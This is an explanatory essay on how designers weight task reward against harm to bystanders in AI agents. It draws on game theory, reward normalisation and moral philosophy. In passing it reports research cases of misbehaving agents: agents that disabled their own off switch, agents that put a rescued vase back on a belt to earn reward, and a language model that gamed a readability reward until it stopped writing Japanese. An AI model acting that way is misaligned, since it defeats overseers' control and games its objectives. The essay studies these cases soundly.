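Suppose ten robots from ten firms split the rent of whichever charging depot they use. A small depot costs 1 a day, a large one costs 20, and either has room for all ten. If they all use the large depot, each pays 2. A selfish robot would move to the small depot and pay 1. A robot with a coefficient of 0.5 would also save 1 by moving, but it would add 2 to the other nine's rent, which it counts as 1, so it gains nothing by moving and stays. All ten can therefore remain at the large depot, paying 20 in total, when the small one would cost them 1.

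This example is from Chen and colleagues, with numbers filled in. They study the *price of anarchy*, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For games about payoffs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The table shows how high the ratio can go in four classes of game when every player has the same coefficient. Ioannis Caragiannis and others had derived the two congestion formulas, and Chen and colleagues extended the general one to a wider range of outcomes and to players who care unequally.

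| Class of game | Formula | $w=0$ | $w=0.5$ | As $w$ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | $(5+4w)/(2+w)$ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost-sharing, 10 players | $10/(1-w)$ | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton congestion | $4/(3+w)$ | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a linear congestion game, the delay on each road or machine grows in proportion to the number of players using it, sometimes on top of a fixed delay. The symmetric singleton version is simpler because every player picks one item from the same list, as when jobs choose between identical queues. Valid utility games include those in which firms choose where to open facilities and each new facility adds less to total utility than the one before.

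These ratios describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, so they don't predict what a particular group will do. The best equilibrium tends to improve with caring. For ten players sharing costs, Chen and colleagues prove that the total cost in the best equilibrium is at most 2.9 times the optimum at $w = 0$ and at most 2 times at $w = 0.5$. Caring therefore makes it matter more which equilibrium the players reach.

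### Considerate cars among selfish drivers

The players in those formulas all care equally. On real roads, a considerate fleet would share space with drivers who mostly care about their own trips. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies traffic in which some drivers give everyone's delay full weight ($w = 1$) and the rest consider only their own.

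A network with three roads is enough to show the problem. This example is rescaled from Hill and Brown's *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024). A thousand delivery robots and a thousand human drivers are crossing town.

| Road | Open to | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | everyone | 10 minutes per thousand vehicles |
| Motorway | human drivers only | always 10 minutes |
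| Back road | everyone | always 20 minutes |

If the robots are selfish, they take the main road, the humans take the motorway, and everybody arrives in 10 minutes. The total travel time is 20,000 minutes, the lowest possible.

Now give the robots a coefficient of 1. Each robot on the main road delays a thousand vehicles by a hundredth of a minute, or 10 minutes in all. Adding its own 10 minutes, it counts the main road as costing 20, the same as the back road, so it is willing to switch. Once the robots have left, the human drivers can move from the motorway to the empty main road, where they again take 10 minutes. The robots now take 20 minutes, the total is 30,000, and nobody has gained anything. (The example relies on ties, but making the back road slightly faster and the motorway slightly slower removes them and changes the totals very little.)

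A lower coefficient doesn't rule this out. If the back road took 15 minutes, the robots would be willing to switch at $w = 0.5$, and the total would rise by a quarter instead of a half.

Brown proves that considerate traffic can raise total travel time by at most half, compared with wholly selfish traffic, if delays rise linearly with traffic and the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side. This worst case occurs when half the traffic is considerate. With a tenth considerate, the total can rise by at most 10%, and when everyone is considerate it can't rise at all. If delays instead rise with the fourth power of traffic, a population that is half considerate can take three times as long as a selfish one. By comparison, a wholly selfish population with linear delays takes at most a third longer than the optimum.

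The robots' problem depends on the rule that keeps them off the motorway. Hill and Brown show that in networks of this type, making more drivers considerate never increases the total if all drivers may use every route. Banning one combination of roads for everyone is enough to break this guarantee. In their example, the total rises from 4 to 5 when half the drivers become considerate.

### Training agents to care

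Researchers have also trained whole populations of agents to care and watched what they do. In an early experiment, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the SVO angle from psychology as a training signal. They computed the observed angle from the ratio of other agents' average reward to the agent's own, gave each agent a target angle, and penalised it for missing the target:

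$$
U = r_{\text{own}} - k\,\lvert \theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{observed}} \rvert .
$$

A target angle differs from a caring coefficient. A 45° target is met when agents receive equal rewards, which can happen whether the orchard is full or barren. An agent with a 90° target still gains from collecting its own apples, because $r_{\text{own}}$ stays in the formula.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which met in groups of five to play Cleanup and an apple-picking game called HarvestPatch. Some populations shared a single target, while others had targets scattered around an average. The table gives each type's average collective reward.

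| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Cleanup, populations with mixed targets averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as populations where every agent had a 90° target, but in HarvestPatch they earned less. McKee and colleagues didn't train a population where every agent had a 75° target, so the Cleanup result could come from the lower average target, the mixture, or both. In the uniform 90° populations, a few agents collected most of the reward.

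Later experiments found similar inequality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, first presented in 2022, trained pairs of agents in Cleanup. Stronger altruism made the agents clean more, but at the extreme both the work and the rewards became very unequal. When both agents maximised their joint reward, in all ten trials one did all the cleaning and the other picked the apples. Agents that also valued equality shared the cleaning in nine out of ten trials and earned about 70% more in total.

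Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, build fairness into the quantity that the coefficient multiplies. Their agents maximise the logarithm of their own expected return plus $w$ times the sum of the logarithms of the others'. A logarithm measures proportional change, so an apple counts for more when it goes to an agent that has few. This also lowers the threshold for cooperation in many dilemmas. Add 1 to every payoff in the loading-bay game, so that all the logarithms exist, and the threshold becomes

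$$
w = \frac{\log 4 - \log 3}{\log 3 - \log 1} \approx 0.26,
$$

compared with 0.5 for ordinary payoffs.

Seven agents then learned to play Clean Up with this objective. They collected the most apples at $w = 0.7$ and the fewest at $w = 1$, where the apples were also less evenly shared. At $w = 0.2$ they put less effort into coordinating the cleaning. In a separate comparison at $w = 1$, agents with the logarithmic objective collected about 120 apples. Agents that maximised the plain total collected about 40, and two of the agents picked nearly all of them.

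Agents rewarded only for the group's total can do badly at maximising it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the learning process. An agent that shares everyone's reward gets credit for apples that others pick, whatever it was doing at the time, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions helped. Willis and colleagues suspect the same problem, since their agents also did best at a coefficient below 1. But their agents did learn to cooperate at $w = 1$, after 18 million steps at each stage of training. Xu and colleagues trained for only 300,000 steps, so some of their agents' failure at $w = 1$ may disappear with longer training. A second, less stable algorithm did best at a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.7, so neither value is a safe recommendation for other settings.

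### One weight for a fleet

A firm that sets one coefficient for all its robots should first decide whether the robots will choose separately. If a single dispatcher controlled all ten robots at the charging depot, it could move them together and cut the rent from 20 to 1. The trap exists only because each robot chooses as if the other nine will stay where they are. Robots from different firms can't move together unless the firms coordinate.

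The remedy for the three-road problem is better prediction, not a lower coefficient. Each robot believed that leaving the main road would save other people 10 minutes, but it saved them no time because human drivers took its place. If the robots had predicted this, they would have stayed on the main road at any coefficient. A lower coefficient would also keep them there, but it would make them less careful in a crowded market, where their estimates of harm may be right.

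Engineers therefore need to test a coefficient with the number of robots they plan to deploy, among people who have had time to adapt, and repeat the test as the fleet grows, because the threshold for cooperation can rise or fall.

Even a well-measured threshold is only the weight at which agents stop harming one another's rewards in games where every player can help or hurt the rest. A pedestrian in the market has nothing to offer the robot in return, and a coefficient of 0.4 that keeps an orchard alive may be far too low to protect her. The firm can give its robots one coefficient for other robots and another for people, and use experiments like these to set only the first.

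## How can task reward and harm to bystanders be put on one scale?

A caring coefficient has no meaning until the designer fixes two units, one for task reward and one for harm. In the delivery example, which counts both in minutes, the robot switches from the shortcut to the detour at a coefficient of 0.4 and stops delivering at 8. If its engineers start counting pedestrians' losses in seconds, the shortcut scores $10 - 360w$ and the detour $8 - 60w$, so the thresholds fall to about 0.007 and 0.13. The robot behaves as before if the engineers also divide its coefficient by 60. If they leave the coefficient at 1, for example, the robot stops delivering parcels.

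If two firms advertise coefficients of 2 and 5, those numbers alone don't show whose robots are more careful. Delays to the task and to bystanders can both be measured in minutes, but a bruise and a late parcel have no obvious common unit.

### Why preferences don't supply a unit

Economists usually treat utility as a number that represents what a person prefers. Suppose a pedestrian is indifferent between a certain bruise and a 10% chance of a broken leg. If her choices meet the consistency conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, a broken leg is ten times as bad for her as a bruise. Utilities of 0, −1 and −10 for no injury, a bruise and a broken leg fit her choices, but so do 0, −100 and −1,000. If a function $u$ fits someone's choices, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Her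 choices don't determine $a$, but multiplying her utilities by 100 divides the robot's thresholds by 100.

The same gap blocks comparisons between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) points out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka.

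The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle such a claim, so anyone who compares two people's satisfactions is making a value judgement. John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make these comparisons constantly, by imagining themselves with another person's circumstances and tastes. He thought people were similar enough for this to be informed guesswork. He also proved that if everyone's preferences and an impartial observer's are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, then the observer's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The caring-coefficient formula has the same form, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

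If Robbins was right, choosing the coefficient is a value judgement, but designers still have to choose one. Any delivery robot that moves through a crowd trades delivery time against bruises to bystanders at some rate, even if its designers never specified that rate.

### Normalising by range or variance

One way to get a common scale is to compute it from the numbers themselves. *Range normalisation* gives the worst available value a score of 0 and the best a score of 1:

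$$
\tilde{x} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} .
$$

The formula converts the delivery robot's savings of 10, 8 and 0 minutes to 1, 0.8 and 0, and the pedestrians' losses of 6, 1 and 0 minutes to 1, 0.17 and 0. The thresholds become 0.24 and 4.8, and they stay the same if the engineers measure time in seconds or hours instead.

The scale now depends on options the robot never takes. At a weight of 0.9, the robot takes the detour. If we add a route through a playground that saves the customer 10 minutes but makes pedestrians lose 60, the shortcut's scaled harm falls from 1 to 0.1. The shortcut then scores 0.91 against 0.78 for the detour, so the robot drives through the market instead.

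A dishonest firm can also exploit the formula by reporting that the detour is no better for the customer than giving up. The three savings then become 1, 0 and 0, and at a weight of 0.9 the robot again takes the shortcut. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, states that a normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can rule out either problem only if it lets one party dictate the result.

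*Variance normalisation* divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

$$
\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)} .
$$

With the three original routes, the thresholds are 0.24 and 4.9, almost the same as before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation because they want each party to have "equal say". A utility function that ranks all options equally has no influence on a decision, and they prove that a function's standard deviation measures its distance from such a function. Other measures of distance lead to range normalisation or to a third method, so the argument depends partly on which measure seems natural. They also derive variance normalisation by asking how much each party expects to gain from a small increase in its voting power.

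Their main subject is how to weigh rival moral theories, where giving each theory equal influence is an attractive aim, but that aim is strange when weighing parcel deliveries against delays to pedestrians. Suppose the market is nearly empty, so that the shortcut delays pedestrians by 6 seconds and the detour delays them by 1 second. Dividing by the spread gives these delays the same scores as delays of 6 minutes and 1 minute, so at a weight of 0.9 the robot takes the detour and delays the customer by 2 minutes to save pedestrians 5 seconds.

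Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by computing the spread over all the decisions an agent might face, which preserves the difference between high and low stakes. They also show that normalising within each decision can produce circular choices, where A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A. The wider calculation requires knowing roughly how every possible option compares, which they admit is often impossible. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes the same difficulty for engineers, since range normalisation needs each reward's range in advance. For harm to bystanders, that means deciding what the worst possible accident is. If it is a death, range normalisation gives a bruise almost no weight.

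### When the scale moves during training

Many training programs normalise rewards automatically, often to keep learning stable. In GRPO, a common method, a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how each attempt scores relative to the others. When there are several rewards, the standard version adds them and then divides by the spread of the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the largest spread then dominates the training signal. By their formula, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

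They trained language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability varied more, and under GRPO one model learned to maximise it by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese altogether. Their remedy normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$
A = \sum_{i} \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{sd}(R_i)} .
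$$

Both correlations in the example become 0.71. Another language model preferred that model's new translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% under GRPO. *GDPO* (2026) uses a similar method. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for dementia care, notes that this benefits safety because a signal about safety violations that varies little but consistently still influences the model.

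Separate normalisation causes two problems for a caring coefficient. First, if the designer multiplies harm by a coefficient of 10 before normalising, the standard deviation also rises tenfold and the coefficient cancels out, so it works only if the program applies it afterwards. Second, normalisation removes the size of the harm. If one attempt in a group of eight hurts somebody and the rest hurt nobody, the harmful attempt gets a harm score of about −2.6, whether the injury was a bumped elbow or a death.

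*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) instead divides every component by the same number, the spread of their sum. This keeps training stable and preserves the ratios between components, so it suits a designer who has chosen the units deliberately.

Separate normalisation also changes the exchange rate as the agent learns. Converted back into minutes, a normalised weight $w$ is worth

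$$
w_{\text{minutes}} = w \times \frac{\text{sd}(\text{task reward})}{\text{sd}(\text{harm})} .
$$

Suppose $w = 1$, and early in training both task reward and harm vary by about 4 minutes between attempts. The effective coefficient is then 1. As the robot learns to steer around people, harm comes to vary by only 0.4 minutes, while task reward still varies by about 4. The effective coefficient is now 10 even though $w$ is still 1, and 10 is above the level at which the robot in the delivery example gives up.

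Range normalisation can drift in a similar way. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes each range from training runs with similar preference weights. If careful agents produce a narrower range of harm than careless ones, the same injury gets a larger normalised value in the careful agents' data.

Some programs deliberately adjust the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to give accurate, short and clear answers to mathematics problems. When people had set the weights, the program multiplied the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the model had just found a better combination of scores. This kept the ratio between the weights the same. When nobody had stated a preference, the program moved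 weight towards the objectives whose learning most improved the model overall. Both methods often did better than fixed weights.

Shifting weight between objectives makes sense when they are just two ways to improve a product, such as accuracy and brevity. But if one objective is avoiding harm, the program could shift weight to speed once the robot's safety record stopped improving. The final weights would then reflect how easy each objective was to learn, rather than anyone's decision about how much a pedestrian's injury matters.

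### Fixing the scale from outside

A designer can instead anchor the scale on one familiar harm:

$$
w = \frac{\text{task reward worth giving up to prevent the reference harm}}{\text{size of that harm in the agent's own units}} .
$$

People can discuss how late a parcel should be to spare someone a sprained ankle more easily than they can discuss an abstract weight. But setting the harm coefficient from one such comparison can't correct a harm estimate whose proportions are wrong. Suppose the designers think a pedestrian's lost minute is worth 1 minute of the customer's time and a broken leg is worth 1,000, but the robot's software scores a broken leg as 100 lost minutes. Matching the designers' value for the lost minute gives a coefficient of 1, and broken legs get a tenth of the intended weight. Matching their value for the broken leg gives a coefficient of 10, and the robot will delay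 a parcel by up to 10 minutes to save a pedestrian one minute.

The best achievable performance is a poor reference point for scaling harm. *MORAL* (2022) divides each reward by the return of a policy trained for that reward. A robot trained only to avoid harm could stay in the depot and cause none, so its return would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

Money is an anchor that covers every kind of harm with a price:

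$$
w = \frac{\text{price of one unit of harm}}{\text{price of one unit of task reward}} .
$$

But these prices depend on wealth. If a rich customer would pay $1 to get the parcel a minute sooner and a poor pedestrian could afford only 10 cents to avoid a minute's delay, the coefficient is 0.1 and the robot drives through the market. Giving everyone's minutes the same price raises the coefficient to 1, and the robot takes the detour. Governments face the same choice when they put a money value on preventing a death.

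The last option is to measure both sides in empowerment, the measure of control that Yang and colleagues used. Their formula for a person in state $s$ is

$$
E(s) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s),
$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $A$ stands for the person's actions and $S_H$ is the state $H$ steps later. The natural unit of empowerment is the bit, for users and bystanders alike. Someone who is equally likely to choose any of four exits has 2 bits, and an assistant that blocks two of them takes away 1 bit.

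The loss of empowerment is one bit whether the blocked exits led to two cafés or to the hospital and the pharmacy. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar objection, that an agent could replace someone's sushi with a vase and leave empowerment unchanged. The formula also depends on what people normally do. A commuter who always walks the same way has no empowerment to lose, so blocking her path would count as harmless. The formula doesn't count pain that leaves someone's options open.

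### Weighting harm and weighting help

Once the units agree, the designer still has to decide whether making a bystander better off should earn the agent anything. Let $B$ be the bystander's expected gain relative to some baseline and $H$ the expected loss. The agent then maximises

$$
\text{task reward} + w_{\text{help}}\,B - w_{\text{harm}}\,H .
$$

If the weights on help and harm are equal, the baseline doesn't affect what the agent does. $B - H$ is the bystander's expected welfare minus the baseline welfare, and subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change their ranking. The main formula from Alamdari and colleagues rewards others' total welfare, so it avoids having to choose a baseline. Their version that penalises only losses gives help zero weight, so the agent's choices depend on the baseline.

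Each version has drawbacks. With both weights at 1, the robot stops for 5 minutes to help a stranger find her keys whenever this saves her 6 minutes, so the customer may wait a long time for a parcel. With no weight on help, the robot passes a wheelchair user stuck at a kerb even if a one-second nudge would save her an hour.

A penalty that ignores gains can fail to stop an agent from disabling its own off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with penalties for changing which states or rewards they could later reach. In one gridworld, with change measured against a baseline of doing nothing, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. Penalising every change also discourages improvements, so the researchers don't recommend it as a general solution.

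### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a precise way to weight harm more heavily than help. Their definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action $\bar{a}$:

$$
h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; U_{\bar{a}} - U_{a}\}\right],
$$

where $U_a$ is the person's utility after the agent's action and $U_{\bar{a}}$ is the utility the default would have produced. The expectation covers uncertainty about the outcome that didn't happen.

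One example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same.

| | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

An agent that considers only survival is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues instead maximise $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the agent's *harm aversion*. Because utility already includes the loss once, a unit of harm counts $1 + \lambda$ times as much as a unit of benefit. Any positive $\lambda$ therefore favours treatment 1. For a bystander, this gives $w_{\text{help}} = w$ and $w_{\text{harm}} = w(1+\lambda)$.

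Harm aversion, $\lambda$, has no units because it compares one person's losses with the same person's gains. Switching from minutes to seconds changes $w$ but not $\lambda$. Even a large $\lambda$ can have a modest effect. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose only from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the best dose, patients could avoid 90% of the expected harm by giving up 2% of the benefit.

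Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example, Alice has a risky investment and her AI assistant knows of a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, because it doesn't reduce the variation in her return, and may cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant doesn't count market losses as harm it caused, and never lowers her expected return.

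This precision requires the agent to have a causal model. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so survival statistics alone can't show how many patients the treatment killed. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any agent whose objective depends only on actual outcomes will choose needless harm after some change in the environment, even if it is retrained. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer testing an AI can't determine from its behaviour alone how much harm its internal model attributes to its decisions.

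### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road without looking and loses 60 minutes if anything hits her. In one case, a cyclist is about to hit her, and a parked robot could prevent it by sounding its horn. In the other, the robot itself is rolling towards her and needs to brake. In both cases the robot does nothing and she is hit. The table shows how many minutes of harm each baseline attributes to the robot.

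| Baseline | Cyclist hits her | Robot rolls into her |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start | 60 | 60 |
| Robot never switched on | 0 | 60 |
| Robot does nothing at this moment | 0 | 0 |
| Normal conduct: brake for people | 0 | 60 |
| Normal conduct: brake and warn people | 60 | 60 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to sound its horn, but also to interfere with many other things. In a gridworld test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. An agent that measured people's welfare would leave the customer alone, but might stop a runner from tiring herself out.

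Comparing with a world in which the robot was never switched on removes that incentive but can create an incentive to undo rescues. When Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, several versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken without them. A penalty for losses to people gives no reason to undo a rescue, but it lets the robot offset later harm against earlier help. After saving a pedestrian from an injury that would have lost her 60 minutes, the robot could take up to 60 minutes from her without leaving her worse off than if it had never been switched on.

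Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour comparing each step with what would follow if the agent did nothing at that moment. This removes the credit, but it also means the rolling robot is not penalised for hitting her, since it would hit her if it did nothing. They acknowledge the problem with the example of a car on a winding road. A driver who does nothing will crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one for every task.

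Richens and colleagues let the default action depend on the situation. A passer-by who doesn't treat a patient has failed to help, while a doctor who neglects a duty to treat has done harm. This definition gives sensible answers about the pedestrian only after somebody has decided whether delivery robots have a duty to warn people, which is partly a moral question about doing and allowing harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition, which instead requires a judgement about what level of utility to treat as the default. If the default is the utility of an unhurt pedestrian, the silent robot has harmed her, because she ended up below that level and sounding the horn would have prevented it.

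Using normal conduct as the standard can also excuse bad habits. If every firm's robots drive through the market, a robot that does the same causes no harm by that standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal to use an agent that always defers to a human as the default, so that the default depends on human judgement rather than on what other robots do. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices the risks of agents' actions and writes the safe default into a contract beforehand, so that an operator can't pick a more flattering one later.

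No choice of default settles every case. Suppose the robot, in a hurry, knocks a pedestrian over and delays her by 30 minutes, but happens to keep her out of the way of a second robot that would have delayed her by 60. She is better off than if the first robot had braked, so the harm by that comparison is zero. Richens and colleagues leave the second robot's collision out of the comparison, which makes the harm 30 minutes. If the first robot instead pushes her aside to save her from the second, and the fall delays her by the same 30 minutes, they keep the second robot's collision in the comparison and find no harm. The two cases have the same causal structure and the same numbers, so the designer has to tell the agent which comparison to use.

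## What moral reasons are there for choosing one weight over another?

Designers who have agreed on units and a baseline still need a reason to prefer one weight to another. In the delivery example, the shortcut saves the customer 10 minutes and delays pedestrians by 6, while the detour saves the customer 8 minutes and delays pedestrians by 1, so the robot takes the detour at any weight between 0.4 and 8. A moral argument therefore changes what the robot does only if it supports a weight outside that range, or if the detour is closed.

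### A minute is a minute

The argument from impartiality is that a choice is better if it leaves people better off in total, no matter who gains or loses. If a minute is worth as much to a pedestrian as to the customer, then $w = 1$. The robot takes the detour, because it gains 7 minutes in total and the shortcut gains only 4.

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill took for granted that gains and losses should be added up, and John Harsanyi finally argued for it in 1955. His aggregation theorem concludes that moral value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. It assumes that a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, both for each person and morally. It also assumes a Pareto principle: a gamble that is at least as good for everyone is morally at least as good, and it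 is morally better if it is also better for someone.

To see how the proof works, score the customer's worst outcome 0 and her best 1, and do the same for one pedestrian. Moral value is 0 when both get their worst and 1 when both get their best. Suppose a route gives the customer $a$ and the pedestrian $p$, and call its moral value $x$. Now compare two coin tosses:

- On heads the customer gets $a$ and the pedestrian gets $p$. On tails both get their worst.
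- On heads the customer gets $a$ and the pedestrian gets his worst. On tails the customer gets her worst and the pedestrian gets $p$.

Each person faces the same odds in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. Let $k_C$ be the moral value of the customer getting her best while the pedestrian gets his worst, and $k_P$ the value of the reverse. Then

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}x = \tfrac{1}{2}k_C\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}k_P\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = k_C\,a + k_P\,p .
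$$

On these scales the caring coefficient is $k_P/k_C$, and the proof does not determine it. Someone still has to decide how much the pedestrian's best outcome matters compared with the customer's. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) explains that extra conditions can make the weights positive and unique, but that the weights still depend on the utility scales.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Equality is therefore a premise of their argument, not a result of the theorem.

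Even with that premise, a minute's delay may not count equally for everyone. Amartya Sen objected that utility in Harsanyi's sense need not rise in proportion to well-being. If utility rises with the square root of well-being, for example, a small loss of well-being counts twice as much for a pedestrian whose well-being is 25 as for a customer whose well-being is 100. This gives priority to people who are worse off, and it would justify a coefficient of 2 if the robot's customers were four times as well off as the people in its way.

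A more serious worry is how much harm impartiality allows. If the only available route saved the customer 10 minutes and delayed one pedestrian by 9, a robot with $w = 1$ would take it. Harsanyi's reply is that an observer with an equal chance of being anyone involved would accept the trip, because an even chance of gaining 10 minutes or losing 9 gains time on average. That is a fair answer to someone who orders parcels about as often as she meets robots, but a stallholder who never orders anything only loses time.

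### Charging for the harm

Economists can reach $w = 1$ without claiming that everyone matters equally. Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that people do too much of an activity when part of its cost falls on others (an *external cost*), and that a tax equal to the harm would correct this. With such a tax, the shortcut is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the customer and the detour is worth 8 − 1 = 7, which are also the totals for everyone. A lower tax would allow some trips that do more harm than good, while a higher one would prevent some worthwhile trips.

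A caring coefficient of 1 works like this tax, except that no money changes hands. But if the firm already compensates pedestrians in full and its engineers subtract the payments from task reward, adding a coefficient of 1 counts the harm twice, for an effective weight of 2. If the detour is closed, a robot that counts the harm once takes the shortcut, for a total gain of 4 minutes. Double counting lowers the shortcut's score to 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot abandons the task.

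Ronald Coase thought Pigou had framed the problem wrongly. In a 1960 paper, quoted at the start of the chapter *Resolving Disputes* in a Fraser Institute book (2023), he wrote, "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." Sending the robot on the detour delays the customer by 2 minutes, just as the shortcut delays pedestrians by 5. For Coase, the problem is to avoid the more serious harm, whoever causes it.

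Coase did not deny that charging for damage can work. In the abridged text published by Teaching American History, he begins with the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. He expects most economists to find the outcome satisfactory if the cattle-raiser pays for all the damage and the pricing system costs nothing to run.

But the people harmed may be able to avoid the harm more easily. Suppose shoppers could keep a lane clear by giving up 1 minute in total. The shortcut would then produce a total gain of 9 minutes and be better than the detour. Yet a robot that expects to take 6 minutes of their time never uses the shortcut, so they have no reason to clear the lane. If bargaining were free, the firm could pay them to do it. A robot can't negotiate with a market full of strangers, so somebody has to choose a weight beforehand.

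Many people will feel that Coase leaves something out, since the shopper was standing at a stall and the robot ran into her. An economist can answer that efficiency settles only what should happen and compensation can settle who should bear the loss, but that answer is weak if nobody pays the compensation.

### Favouring one's own projects

For a weight below 1, we need a reason why an agent may favour its own side. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, offers one. People care about their own projects far more than an impartial ranking would justify, and a morality that always demanded the best overall outcome would make them abandon those projects whenever strangers stood to gain slightly more. He therefore proposes a *prerogative*, a permission to count one's own interests up to $M$ times as heavily as other people's. Someone may choose an option $P$ over a better alternative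 $A$ as long as

$$
\text{others' loss from } P \text{ instead of } A \;\le\; M \times \text{own loss from } A \text{ instead of } P .
$$

The shortcut takes 5 more minutes of pedestrians' time than the detour but saves the customer 2 minutes. If we treat the robot and its customer as one person for now, the shortcut is permitted when $5 \le 2M$, so the smallest $M$ that permits it is 2.5. The corresponding coefficient is $w = 1/M = 0.4$, the weight at which the two routes tie. Scheffler doesn't propose a value for $M$, and he later called the mathematical precision "wholly artificial".

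In his 1984 review *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan noticed that the formula depends only on the size of a loss, not on who causes it. Most of us think we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But any $M$ large enough to let us keep the money also lets us kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. The robot has the same problem. With a weight of 0.4, it may refuse to spend 2 minutes to save a stranger 5, but it may also cost a stranger 5 minutes to save itself 2.

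Kagan also questions the foundation. People do favour their own projects, but he sees no explanation of why that should make it permissible.

Scheffler answered the uncle example in a 1992 essay, which he revised for a later edition of the book. He argued that a murderer normally suffers guilt, shame and the risk of prison, so a person who refrains from murder gives up much less than $10,000. Scheffler admitted that this seems to excuse a killer who has no qualms. A delivery robot has no qualms either, so the argument gives a reason to protect pedestrians only to the extent that the firm faces penalties.

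His other answer is to change the prerogative, so that people may favour their own projects but may not harm others when doing so makes the overall outcome worse. He points out that a world where people routinely hurt each other for gain would be terrible, and that rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than duties to help. He does not claim to have proved that the prerogative must take this form.

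This "no-harm" version fits the separate weights on harm and help, because harm that the robot causes gets a weight of 1 and only the weight on help can fall to $1/M$. The robot may no longer take the shortcut, because the shortcut harms pedestrians and leaves everyone 3 minutes worse off in total than the detour. With $M = 2.5$, it may still decline to stop for 5 minutes to help a stranger unless stopping would save her more than 12.5 minutes.

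### Borrowing a prerogative

Scheffler's reason applies to someone with a life to lead. A delivery robot has no projects of its own, and the time it saves benefits its principal, so the robot has no claim of its own to an $M$ above 1.

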